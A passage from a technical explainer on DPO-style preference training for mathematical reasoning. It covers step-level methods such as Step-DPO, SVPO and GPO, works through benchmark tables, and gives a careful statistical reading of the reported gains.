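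The new term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen solution, which is the solution's negative log-likelihood (NLL) divided by its length in tokens. The team set β to 0.1 and α to 1. Each round started from the previous round's model and also used it as the reference, so β restrained how far the model moved within a round but not its total distance from the original Llama model.

They ran the same method on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table shows accuracy in percent. The SFT and plain DPO rows are for models trained on the same kind of first-round data that the new method uses.

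| Training of Llama-2-70B-chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then plain DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the NLL term, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

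GSM8K accuracy rose by 26 points in four rounds, without adding new math problems. Formatting can badly distort GSM8K scores but probably explains little of this gain, because the starting score of 55.6% is close to the 56.8% that Llama 2's developers reported for the 70-billion-parameter model with eight worked examples in its prompt.

### What the added term did

SFT on the chosen GSM8K solutions made the rejected ones more likely too. Plain DPO widened the gap in likelihood between the two, but it also made the chosen solutions less likely, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Combining the SFT and DPO terms in the loss made the chosen solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

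The pair from the earlier examples, with reference log-probabilities of −50 (chosen) and −48 (rejected), shows why. Suppose the chosen solution has 100 tokens, and compare two places where training could end up:

| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss | NLL term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both become less likely | −55 | −60 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| The chosen one becomes more likely | −47 | −52 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

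DPO's loss is the same in both cases. The NLL term makes the second outcome the better one.

The NLL term also keeps pushing up the chosen solution's log-probability after DPO's effect has faded. DPO's upward push, β × σ(−margin), starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.01 once the margin reaches 2.2. The NLL term's push is α / |chosen|, a constant 0.01 for a 100-token solution. For a 10,000-token reasoning trace it would be only 0.0001, so a value of α that suits short solutions may do almost nothing for long ones.

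How much each term contributed depended on the task. On GSM8K, SFT alone gained 9.6 points, plain DPO gained 6.2, and the combined loss gained 17.5, slightly more than the two separate gains added together. On MATH, SFT alone scored within a point of the combined loss, so the wrong solutions added little in the first round. On ARC-Challenge, plain DPO achieved most of the combined loss's gain.

Running SFT first was no substitute for the NLL term. Plain DPO after SFT reached only 60.3% on GSM8K, whereas the combined loss reached 73.1% with or without SFT first. Pang and colleagues suggest that plain DPO is weak because the probability of chosen solutions falls during training. That fits GSM8K but can't be the whole explanation, because on MATH the chosen solutions became slightly more likely under plain DPO and accuracy still didn't improve.

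### Why the gains shrank

The four GSM8K rounds added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. The last gain is about half the standard error of a score on the 1,319 test questions, so progress had effectively stopped.

One reason is that a better model makes fewer mistakes to learn from. If it solves a problem 95% of the time, 30 samples include at least one wrong solution 79% of the time. At 99%, that falls to 26%. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. For GSM8K, the team raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in the last two rounds to produce more errors. This kept the number of pairs up, but errors that appear only at a high temperature may be less useful, since the model rarely makes them in normal use.

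The problems also stayed the same throughout. Doubling the number of pairs taken from the first round's solutions raised accuracy only from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round raised it to 78.0%. Pang and colleagues conclude that updating the model matters more than adding pairs. But a second round also resets the reference model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new solutions.

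### Making wrong solutions on purpose

A developer who already has correct worked solutions can create the errors deliberately. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) split GSM8K's human-written solutions into steps and used two methods to make a wrong version of each step. The prompt contained the problem and the correct earlier steps.

**Digit corruption** replaces every digit in a step with a random one. For example, "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" becomes "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May". This takes almost no computation and can produce any number of wrong versions. But the mistakes differ from those a model makes itself, and a model could learn to reject many of them just by checking whether the numbers match the problem.

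**Weak-model generation** uses a smaller model to write the next step and labels that step as rejected. The errors are more natural, but the step may be correct. In the paper's example, Llama 2 7B's version of the first step also gives 24 clips for May, so the pair would train the model against a correct step. To avoid this, the team also corrupted the digits in the weak model's steps, and found this essential.

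With Falcon2-11B, digit corruption worked better on mathematics:

| Training of Falcon2-11B | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 31.5 | 76.1 |
| SFT | 55.4 | 30.7 | 75.6 |
| DPO, digit corruption | 58.9 | 35.0 | 76.0 |
| DPO, steps from Gemma 2B with corrupted digits | 53.7 | 29.9 | 75.9 |
| DPO, steps from Llama 7B with corrupted digits | 56.1 | 30.7 | 77.1 |

Making three corrupted versions of each step raised GSM8K accuracy slightly further, to 59.3%. This is 4.6 percentage points above the untrained model, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 8.47%. AQuA, a set of algebra questions, has only 254 test items, so the 3.5-point gain there amounts to nine questions.

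Llama 2 improved far more from training on its own mistakes than Falcon did from training on manufactured ones, although both began near 55% on GSM8K. This isn't a fair comparison of the two sources of errors, because the models differ in size and prior training, and Lahlou and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters. Manufactured errors are most useful when a model makes too few mistakes of its own.

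### Preferring longer reasoning traces

By 2025 reasoning traces had grown from a few lines to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek-R1 checks and revises its work in its traces, and developers often train smaller models to imitate these traces. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Preference Optimization*, found that the benefit levels off when a model keeps training on the same traces. Their method, ThinkPO, reuses those traces as chosen responses and uses short solutions to the same problems, generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as rejected responses.

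In about 8,080 of the 10,080 pairs, both solutions reach the same final answer, so they differ in their working and hardly at all in correctness. In the other 2,000, the short solution reaches a different answer from DeepSeek-R1's.

The table shows accuracy before and after ThinkPO for a Qwen2.5 7B model that the team had trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and for DeepSeek's own model of the same size. GPQA tests graduate-level science, and OlympiadBench tests olympiad mathematics.

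| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B after SFT | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | 82.8 → 83.4 | 87.4 → 91.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 → 26.7 | 56.7 → 43.3 |
| GPQA | 35.4 → 36.9 | 47.0 → 49.5 |
| GSM8K | 93.9 → 93.0 | 87.2 → 87.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.5 → 46.9 | 58.6 → 58.6 |
| Average | 55.3 → 57.4 | 67.4 → 66.0 |

The paper's main claim is an 8.6% increase in accuracy for the first model. That figure is the average of the relative gains on five benchmarks, and most of it comes from AIME, where going from six correct answers to eight out of 30 counts as a gain of a third. Without AIME, the average relative gain is 2.4%. AIME also lowers the second model's average, because that model solved 17 problems before training and 13 after.

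The best evidence for the method comes from a third model, Bespoke-Stratos-7B, which Yang and colleagues tested at three sampling temperatures. Its accuracy, averaged over the three temperatures, rose on all five benchmarks, by 0.7 to 4.6 points, so a small improvement seems real.

It is less clear whether longer traces caused the improvement. The first model's average response grew from 9,117 tokens to 11,040, and the team attributes the better accuracy to this extra reasoning, but they didn't test whether simply making the SFT model reason for longer would have the same effect. When they trained on three sets of 1,000 pairs, with average length differences of 621, 1,525 and 4,758 tokens, the set with the smallest difference did best overall. Most of its lead again came from a few AIME problems.

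### The DPO stage of Olmo 3 Think

Preference pairs can help a stronger model, such as Olmo 3 Think, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025. Its training starts with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning. Developers of most open reasoning models at the time had skipped DPO because they saw preference training as a way to improve style and helpfulness.

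The developers applied Delta Learning to whole traces. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, both with a reasoning trace. The developers filtered out chosen responses that covered unsuitable topics or mentioned other developers' models, but did not filter the rejected ones. The larger model's response is always labeled as chosen, so a chosen solution can be wrong and a rejected one right. This labeling also works for prompts without a checkable answer, and the 200,000 prompts include chat and safety as well as mathematics and code.

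The contrast between the two responses was essential. On a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, more SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The developers suspect the drop occurred because Qwen3 32B's traces were weaker than those the model had already imitated, but they didn't test this directly. Qwen3 32B outscored the SFT model on all ten benchmarks.

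The scores below are for the released models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL). OMEGA contains mathematics problems, ZebraLogic logic puzzles, and LiveCodeBench programming problems.

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT → DPO → RL | 32B: SFT → DPO → RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 → 74.6 → 71.6 | 73.5 → 76.0 → 76.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 |
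| OMEGA | 37.8 → 40.5 → 45.0 | 43.1 → 45.2 → 50.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 → 60.6 → 66.5 | 70.5 → 74.5 → 76.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 |

DPO added about 5 points on AIME 2025 and 6 or 7 on LiveCodeBench at both model sizes. These AIME scores average 32 attempts at each problem, so they vary less by chance than ThinkPO's. Reinforcement learning helped more on OMEGA and on IFEval, where DPO had lowered both models' scores by 2 or 3 points. The 32-billion-parameter model was also far from done improving with reinforcement learning. A longer run, released as Olmo 3.1, raised its AIME 2025 score from 72.5 to 78.1.

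To find out whether DPO was worth keeping before reinforcement learning, the developers ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7-billion-parameter model from each starting point. The figures are averages over ten benchmarks:

| Starting point | Before RLVR | After RLVR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 | 1.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |

The paper describes RLVR as yielding greater improvements after DPO. The final score was higher with DPO first, but RLVR itself added slightly less than it did without DPO. About a third of the final 2.2-point lead comes from GPQA, one of the noisiest benchmarks in the set, and each score comes from a single evaluation.

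The advantage of starting RLVR from the DPO model rather than the SFT model also varied by task. On OMEGA, which the RLVR data targeted, both starting points led to about the same result. On AIME 2025, the run that started from SFT nearly caught up. On AlpacaEval, where RLVR brought little improvement, the DPO model kept its lead. DPO's lasting contribution may therefore be largest for abilities that the later rewards don't cover.

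### SmolLM3

A few months earlier, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) had introduced a 3-billion-parameter model that can either answer directly or write a reasoning trace first. According to *The Smol Training Playbook*, the developers found no existing preference data with reasoning traces, so they generated more than 250,000 pairs with the same two Qwen3 models. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, using prompts from Tülu 3's preference data.

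The SmolLM3 team compared several losses and chose APO-Zero, which in an early test scored 15 to 20 points higher on IFEval than the SFT model. IFEval tests only instruction-following, though the playbook presents this gain as evidence that preference training teaches models to reason better. The training prompts in that test were also about following precise instructions, which may be why SmolLM3 improved on IFEval while Olmo 3 Think, trained on a much broader mix, got worse.

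Training degraded answers with reasoning traces more easily than direct answers. Their quality fell when the learning rate exceeded about a tenth of the SFT rate, and fell somewhat with more than 100,000 pairs. The final run used 169,000 pairs and a learning rate of 1e-6. The team then skipped reinforcement learning, mostly for lack of time.

The playbook also gives scores for each training stage of another small model, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning. After SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a DPO stage on sampled solutions raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 89.3% to 93.6%. The GPQA score barely changed, from 48.3% to 49.0%. Reinforcement learning then added 1 point on MATH and 3 on GPQA.

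### New ability or greater reliability?

A model can score higher because it has learned to solve new problems or because it succeeds more often at problems it could already solve. Researchers separate the two effects with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and training raises that to 90%. Single-attempt accuracy on that problem improves greatly, but even before training, 32 attempts would have produced at least one correct solution 97% of the time.

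Pang and colleagues report a related measure, majority voting, which takes the most common answer among 32 samples. Before training, voting raised the Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 70.7%, so the model could already solve many of the problems it missed in a single attempt. After four rounds of training, it scored 81.6% in one attempt and 88.7% with voting. The single-attempt score exceeds the original voting score, so training did more than make the model consistently give its original most common answer. The gain could still have been mostly in reliability, because voting misses problems where the correct answer is in the minority. The method also suggests this, since the model itself generated every chosen solution except the human-written ones.

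Olmo 3 Think offers better evidence of new ability. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the DPO model had higher pass@k than the SFT model at every k up to 32, and the developers conclude that DPO expanded what the model can solve. This is plausible, since the chosen traces came from a stronger model and could contain methods that the SFT model lacked. But 32 attempts are too few to show that the SFT model couldn't solve a problem. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, its pass@32 on that problem is 28%. If DPO raises the success rate to one in 20, pass@32 rises to 81%, even though the SFT model could already solve the problem.

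ThinkPO looks more like a change in the models' habits. They had already learned to write long reasoning traces, and ThinkPO training made those traces longer, with more words such as "wait" and "hmm".

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A bad solution can pass a check of its final answer. In the clips problem, a model could double April's sales to get 96 for May, then average the two months when the question asks for the total. The result is (48 + 96) / 2 = 72, the correct answer. The recipe would label this solution as chosen and train the model to repeat both mistakes.

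Such luck is uncommon when the answer can be any number, but with four choices a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If a model reasons its way to the answer in 40% of attempts and guesses in the rest, it will be right in 55% of attempts, and 27% of those correct solutions will be guesses. Pang and colleagues raise this problem for ARC-Challenge. Accuracy still improved there, which suggests that DPO can tolerate a fair number of lucky solutions but doesn't show that the reasoning in those solutions improved.

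Yes-or-no questions are even easier to answer correctly by luck. For legal questions of this kind, *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) based its pairs on the reasoning. A stronger model examined a small model's answers and described the errors in general terms, such as ignoring the time frame when calculating a limitation period. It then wrote a rejected response that made one of these errors and a chosen response that corrected it. The team kept only the pairs in which the small model rated the flawed response as more likely to be correct.

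A language model judged the reasoning, which was scored separately from the verdicts. On a test of whether a legal conclusion follows from a statute, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 66% to 75% on verdicts and from 37% to 43% on reasoning. If the judge was right, at least 32% of the trained model's answers combined a correct verdict with faulty reasoning. A program that checked only verdicts would have accepted all of those answers as chosen responses for the next round.

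## Pairing single reasoning steps

Checking only the final answer can also count good reasoning as bad. Suppose a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, drops 9 rolls, packs the rest in bags of 7 and sells each bag for $3. The ingredients cost $5, and the problem asks for the profit. One wrong solution goes as follows:

1. 6 × 12 = 72 rolls
2. 72 − 9 = 63 rolls left
3. 63 / 7 = 9 bags
4. 63 × 3 = $189 in sales
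5. 189 − 5 = $184 profit

The first three steps are right. Step 4 charges $3 for each roll instead of each bag, and step 5 subtracts correctly but uses the wrong number. If this solution is the rejected response in a pair, DPO appears to lower the probability of all five steps, including the three that any correct solution needs.

### What cancels in the loss

That isn't quite what happens if the two solutions share an opening. The log-probability of a solution is a sum over its tokens, so it splits into two parts:

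log π(solution | x) = log π(opening | x) + log π(ending | x, opening)

If both solutions begin with exactly the same three steps, the log ratio for those steps appears in both implicit rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels it, just as it cancels Z(x), so the loss depends only on the two endings.

Two separately sampled solutions rarely start with the same words. If the chosen one begins "She has 6 × 12 − 9 = 63 rolls to sell", DPO makes that sentence more likely and the three equally correct steps above less likely. Sound steps after the error in step 4 also become less likely, such as subtracting the cost of ingredients in step 5.

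For the shared opening to cancel, the loss must also sum the log ratios over tokens rather than average them. Length-normalised DPO divides each solution's log ratio by that solution's length, so part of the opening's log ratio remains when the lengths differ. Training pushes the opening's probability up if the chosen solution has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200, and down if the lengths are reversed.

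### Step-DPO

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, dealt with both problems by cutting the pair down to one step. The problem and the correct earlier steps become the prompt, and the two responses are a right and a wrong next step:

−log σ(β log[π(right | x, earlier) / π_ref(right | x, earlier)] − β log[π(wrong | x, earlier) / π_ref(wrong | x, earlier)])

Pairing single reasoning steps uses the ordinary DPO loss with a longer prompt. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reasonably describes the method as closer to a way of constructing data than to a new loss.

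The data come from a three-stage pipeline:

1. **Error collection.** The model solves problems with known answers, using a prompt that makes it number its steps. The developers keep the solutions with wrong final answers.
2. **Step localisation.** GPT-4 or a person reads each solution and finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected response.
3. **Rectification.** The model writes several new continuations from the last correct step. The developers keep those that reach the right answer and take the first step of one as the chosen response. GPT-4 or a person can then remove chosen steps that are wrong despite the right final answer.

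In the baker example, the prompt would contain the problem and steps 1 to 3. The rejected response is step 4 alone, "63 × 3 = $189 in sales", so step 5 doesn't affect the loss. A successful continuation might supply the preferred response, "9 × 3 = $27 in sales". Suppose the reference model gives the right step a log-probability of −2.0 and the wrong one −1.2, and training moves these to −1.6 and −2.2. The right step's probability rises from 14% to 20%, and the wrong one's falls from 30% to 11%. The log ratios are 0.4 and −1.0. With β = 0.4, the value the team used for most models, the margin is 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 and the loss is 0.45.

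The full dataset had about 10,000 pairs. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models for eight epochs and those above 30 billion for four, compared with the single epoch common in chat training. Because the dataset is small, this came to only about 300 to 600 updates.

In 2024 the models were Qwen2 7B and 72B, after SFT on 299,000 solutions. The table shows accuracy on the 5,000 test problems in MATH:

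| Training | 7B (%) | 72B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.8 | 61.7 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| Step-DPO, 5,000 pairs | 55.8 | 64.1 |
| Step-DPO, 10,000 pairs | 55.8 | 64.7 |

Doubling the data did not change the smaller model's score and raised the larger model's by 0.6 points. Across the SFT models, gains on MATH ranged from 1.0 point at 7 billion parameters to 3.0 at 72 billion. Step-DPO also added 1.5 points to a DeepSeekMath model already trained with reinforcement learning.

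Lai and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 or the model itself should write the correct step. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.1% with GPT-4's corrections and 55.8% with its own. They attribute the difference to the reference model assigning GPT-4's wording a low probability, which is hard to raise in training. The rejected steps were the model's own errors in both cases, so this result doesn't conflict with Cai and colleagues' finding that rejected programs from smaller models worked better.

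### How large are the gains?

An accuracy of 55% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 5,000), or about 0.7 points, so the 0.7-point advantage of self-written steps is no larger than one standard error.

Comparing two models is somewhat more precise than this figure suggests, because both answer the same problems and only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. With 500 such problems, the standard error of the difference is √500 / 5,000, or 0.45 points, and with 1,000 it is 0.63. Step-DPO's 0.8-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is therefore perhaps 1.3 to 1.8 standard errors. At 72 billion, its 1.6-point lead is 2.5 to 3.6 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to the choice of test problems. Neither calculation accounts for randomness in training, and the comparison gives only one score per model.

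AIME has far too few problems to measure the effect of Step-DPO reliably. After Step-DPO, the 72-billion-parameter SFT model's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 exam rose from 1 to 3, while Qwen2 72B Instruct's fell from 5 to 4. At an accuracy of 10%, the standard error of a score is about 1.6 problems.

Xu and colleagues later tested the released Qwen2 7B and DeepSeekMath models and found the same gains as the original paper, 1.0 and 1.2 points. But all four scores, before and after training, were about a point lower than first reported, so differences in testing can be as large as the gain. Xu and colleagues also trained two other models with Step-DPO, and one, Llama 3 8B, lost 0.8 points.

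*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) repeated the training on seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. MATH scores rose for all seven, by an average of 0.9 points, and GSM8K scores rose by an average of 0.3. If Step-DPO had no effect, all seven MATH scores would rise one time in 128, so a gain of about one point on MATH is probably real for models of this size. Neither team repeated the experiment at 72 billion parameters, where the original gain was largest.

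A model's score on a smaller test can depend heavily on how researchers run the test. On 385 problems from China's 2023 university entrance exam, what appears to be the same Qwen2 SFT model scored 33.0% in the 2025 paper and 46.2% in the 2026 one.

### Planting errors after a chosen step

Step-DPO needs someone to find the error. *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a correct solution and gets the model to make errors after a chosen point.

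They picked a random intermediate step, kept everything up to it, and had the model write the rest at a higher sampling temperature. They repeated this until the model reached a wrong answer. A constant high temperature tended to produce garbled text, which contains no useful mistake, so they started at 1.1 and raised the temperature by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4. The original ending became the chosen response and the new one the rejected response. The shared opening cancels, as described above.

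The method assumes that a solution with the right final answer has sound steps. In 87 such solutions, the team found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. The location of the planted error is less certain, because the model may write several more correct steps after the branch before it goes wrong. DPO still lowers the probability of those correct steps.

The team mixed these pairs with ordinary whole-solution pairs. To check that any gain didn't simply come from extra data, they also ran DPO with about as many whole-solution pairs in total. The scores are for MATH:

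| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO with equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B trained on GPT-4's solutions | 43.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 42.9 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| InternLM2 20B | 55.8 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

Step-Controlled DPO scored highest on all four models, but its lead over the better of the two DPO runs was 2.0 points for one model and 0.5 or less for the other three. For MathCoder, adding whole-solution pairs lowered the DPO score by 1.8 points, so Step-Controlled DPO's lead is that much larger against the equal-data DPO run than against the smaller one.

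Lu and colleagues report that the method worked on solutions written in prose or in prose mixed with code, but was not very effective on solutions written purely as code.

### Finding better steps by tree search

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (SVPO), compared steps by how often they led to correct answers. They used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. Each branch of the tree is a possible next step, and the search repeats four operations:

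1. Starting from the problem, it moves down the tree, favouring steps that have done well or that it has rarely tried.
2. At the end of a branch, the model proposes several next steps.
3. If a solution finishes there, it receives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An unfinished solution receives 0.
4. The search updates the average value of every step on the path.

Suppose the search has visited each of two candidates for the baker's fourth step four times. The results for "9 × 3 = $27" are 1, 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.75. The results for "63 × 3 = $189" are −1, 0, −1 and −1, an average of −0.75. The first becomes the chosen step and the second the rejected one. Nobody has to judge the steps directly, but a lower value doesn't prove that a step is wrong, because the model may reach the right answer more often from one correct step than from another.

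DeepSeekMath 7B, using a Python interpreter for calculations, scored 56.9% on MATH after SFT, 57.1% with whole-solution DPO and 59.5% with SVPO. SVPO also trains a small value model to predict how promising a partial solution is, and adds a loss term that links the policy's implicit rewards to those predictions. Without that term the score was 58.3%, so the step pairs don't account for the whole gain over DPO.

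The value model was also useful after training, raising accuracy to 64.4% when it picked the best of five candidates at each step. This score isn't comparable with the single-attempt scores because the method requires more computation for every answer. The value model also transferred better than the implicit reward, which ranked training pairs accurately but did poorly on pairs from the test problems.

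Another 2024 method, MCTS-DPO by Yuxi Xie and colleagues, combines tree search with repeated rounds of preference training. Xu and colleagues note that it keeps the ordinary DPO loss, so the search changes only the training data.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas the reward models described so far score only the finished response. Early versions relied on people to label the steps. A later approach, Math-Shepherd, has the model finish the solution several times from each step and uses the share of correct answers as the label. Labeling 32 five-step solutions this way, with eight continuations per step, takes 1,280 continuations per problem.

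Xu and colleagues found a shortcut that takes much less computation. They sampled 32 solutions per problem and labeled every step by its final answer, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The baker's first three steps would receive 0 in the failed solution, but similar steps would receive 1 in the successful ones. Over many solutions, the process reward model can learn roughly how often a kind of step leads to a correct answer. Building the training data took 8.5 hours of A100 GPU time. Adding continuations increased the GPU time steeply and changed accuracy by only about a point when the reward model picked the best of 15 answers.

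Full-Step-DPO uses these scores to weight every step in the gradient. With r for a step's score, its weight is

exp(γ × r) / Σ exp(γ × r) in a chosen solution

exp(−γ × r) / Σ exp(−γ × r) in a rejected solution

where each sum runs over the steps of that solution. Good steps in chosen solutions get a stronger upward push, and bad steps in rejected ones get a stronger downward push.

With the paper's setting of γ = 0.5, the effect is mild. If the reward model scores the baker's five steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the first three get weights of 0.17 and the last two 0.25, so the three correct steps still receive half of the downward push. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, no step can receive more than e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution.

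The weights in each solution also add up to 1, so a ten-step solution has no more total weight than a five-step one. The paper describes the method as equivalent to plain DPO when γ approaches zero, but the method still divides by the number of steps. Some of the method's advantage over DPO may come from this normalisation rather than the step scores.

The results on MATH were:

| Model | SFT | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
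|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Full-Step-DPO beat Step-DPO by 1.6 and 3.2 points on the weaker models, but by only 0.3 and 0.5 on the stronger ones. The DPO column is a poor baseline because Qwen2's score fell by 34 points, while the same model gained slightly from DPO in Lai and colleagues' experiment. Something in this set-up must have caused the drop, since pairing whole solutions doesn't always lead to one. A low β of 0.05 may have contributed.

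### Looking for critical steps

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO* (Guided Pivotal Optimization), looked for the step that most improves the model's chance of success. The model continues from the end of each step four times, and a program counts the correct answers. The step's advantage is the change in the success rate since the previous step. For the baker's solution, the counts might be:

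| After step | Correct continuations out of 4 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

GPO selects the step with the highest advantage, here step 3. The model then writes new endings from that point, and one correct and one incorrect ending form a pair. Both solutions share step 3, so its probability cancels in the DPO loss, and DPO trains only on what follows. Here GPO would branch at the same place as Step-DPO without identifying the error. In other solutions, the most helpful step may come long before the first mistake.

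Four continuations give a rough estimate. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is 25 percentage points, as large as the advantage of step 3 in the example. In the paper's tests, accuracy generally improved with more continuations and levelled off after about 12.

The paper's theorem about preference training concerns a simpler procedure. Both members of a pair are single next steps, drawn by the reference model from the same partial solution, and their advantages determine the preference through the Bradley–Terry formula. The best policy is then

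π(step | x, earlier) ∝ π_ref(step | x, earlier) × exp(advantage / β)

This is the formula from DPO's original derivation, with the advantage in place of the reward. If the right fourth step has an advantage of +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75, then with β = 0.5 the odds of writing the right step rather than the wrong one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The theorem shows that this step-level training has the same solution as a form of reinforcement learning that weights steps by their advantages. The theorem doesn't apply to GPO as the team ran it, because GPO compares whole endings and labels them by their final answers.

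On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, adding GPO to DPO raised the score on 500 MATH problems from 82.4% to 86.8%. GPO also improved PPO and three other preference methods on all seven benchmarks in the paper. With PPO, branching at a random step scored 79.9% on MATH, compared with 87.9% for the selected step, which suggests that the choice of step matters.

These gains call for caution because the same model scored much higher before training in the ThinkPO experiments described earlier. It started at 87.4% on MATH and 56.7% on AIME 2024 there, whereas Yu and colleagues measured 71.6% and 13.3%. Even after GPO with DPO, its MATH score was slightly below the ThinkPO starting score. Differences in sampling or in the length allowed for answers could explain the gap in starting scores, and training may partly have taught the model to cope with the test conditions.

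The paper also describes the scores in its main comparison of training methods as averages of three runs, but every MATH and AIME score there corresponds to a whole number of correctly solved problems. Averages of runs with different results would be unlikely to all match whole numbers, so these scores may come from single runs.

In a small study, 50 students chose the most critical step in each of five solutions from four options, which were GPO's choice and three random steps. Between 44% and 88% picked GPO's step, compared with 25% expected by chance. Because the other options were random, the study didn't test GPO against plausible alternatives.

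### What each method costs

All five methods need problems with checkable answers. They differ mostly in how much sampling or judging they add:

| Method | What the pair compares | Main extra cost | Gain over whole-solution DPO on MATH (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | Two versions of one step | GPT-4 or a person reads each wrong solution; new continuations for the chosen step | 0.8 and 1.6 |
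| Step-Controlled DPO | Two endings after a random step | Resampling until an ending is wrong | 0.3 to 2.2, with equal data |
| SVPO | Two versions of one step | Up to 10 search trees per problem; a small value model | 2.4 |
| Full-Step-DPO | Two whole solutions with weighted steps | 32 solutions per problem; training a process reward model | 1.5 with DeepSeekMath; DPO failed on the other models |
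| GPO | Two endings after a critical step | Four continuations per step; 1.8 times the data preparation time | 4.4 |

The gains come from different models and test conditions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For a developer who already samples solutions and checks their answers, Step-Controlled DPO is the easiest to add, because it needs no judge or extra network. Step-DPO is more attractive when a reliable judge is cheap. Its released dataset is free to reuse, but the errors in it come from older models.

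### Teaching a model to correct a bad step

The methods so far make a wrong step less likely, but they don't teach the model what to do after writing one. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* adds a second stage after Step-DPO to teach this. In this stage, the prompt includes the wrong step. The chosen response flags the mistake and gives the correct step, while the rejected response continues from the error.

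In the baker example, the prompt would end with "63 × 3 = $189 in sales". The chosen continuation might be "Wait, that step is wrong. 9 × 3 = $27 in sales", and the rejected one would be "189 − 5 = $184 profit". The second-stage dataset reuses Step-DPO's pairs and adds stock phrases for flagging errors, so its 8,416 examples required no new labels. In a second version, GPT-4o explains each mistake.

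Averaged over the seven models, the second stage without explanations improved on Step-DPO by 0.2 points on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K. With explanations, the gains were 0.5 and 0.6 points. The largest improvement was on 272 university-level science problems, where the version without explanations beat Step-DPO by an average of 2.5 points. Most of that gain came from two models, and a single score on a test of this size has a standard error of 2 to 3 points.

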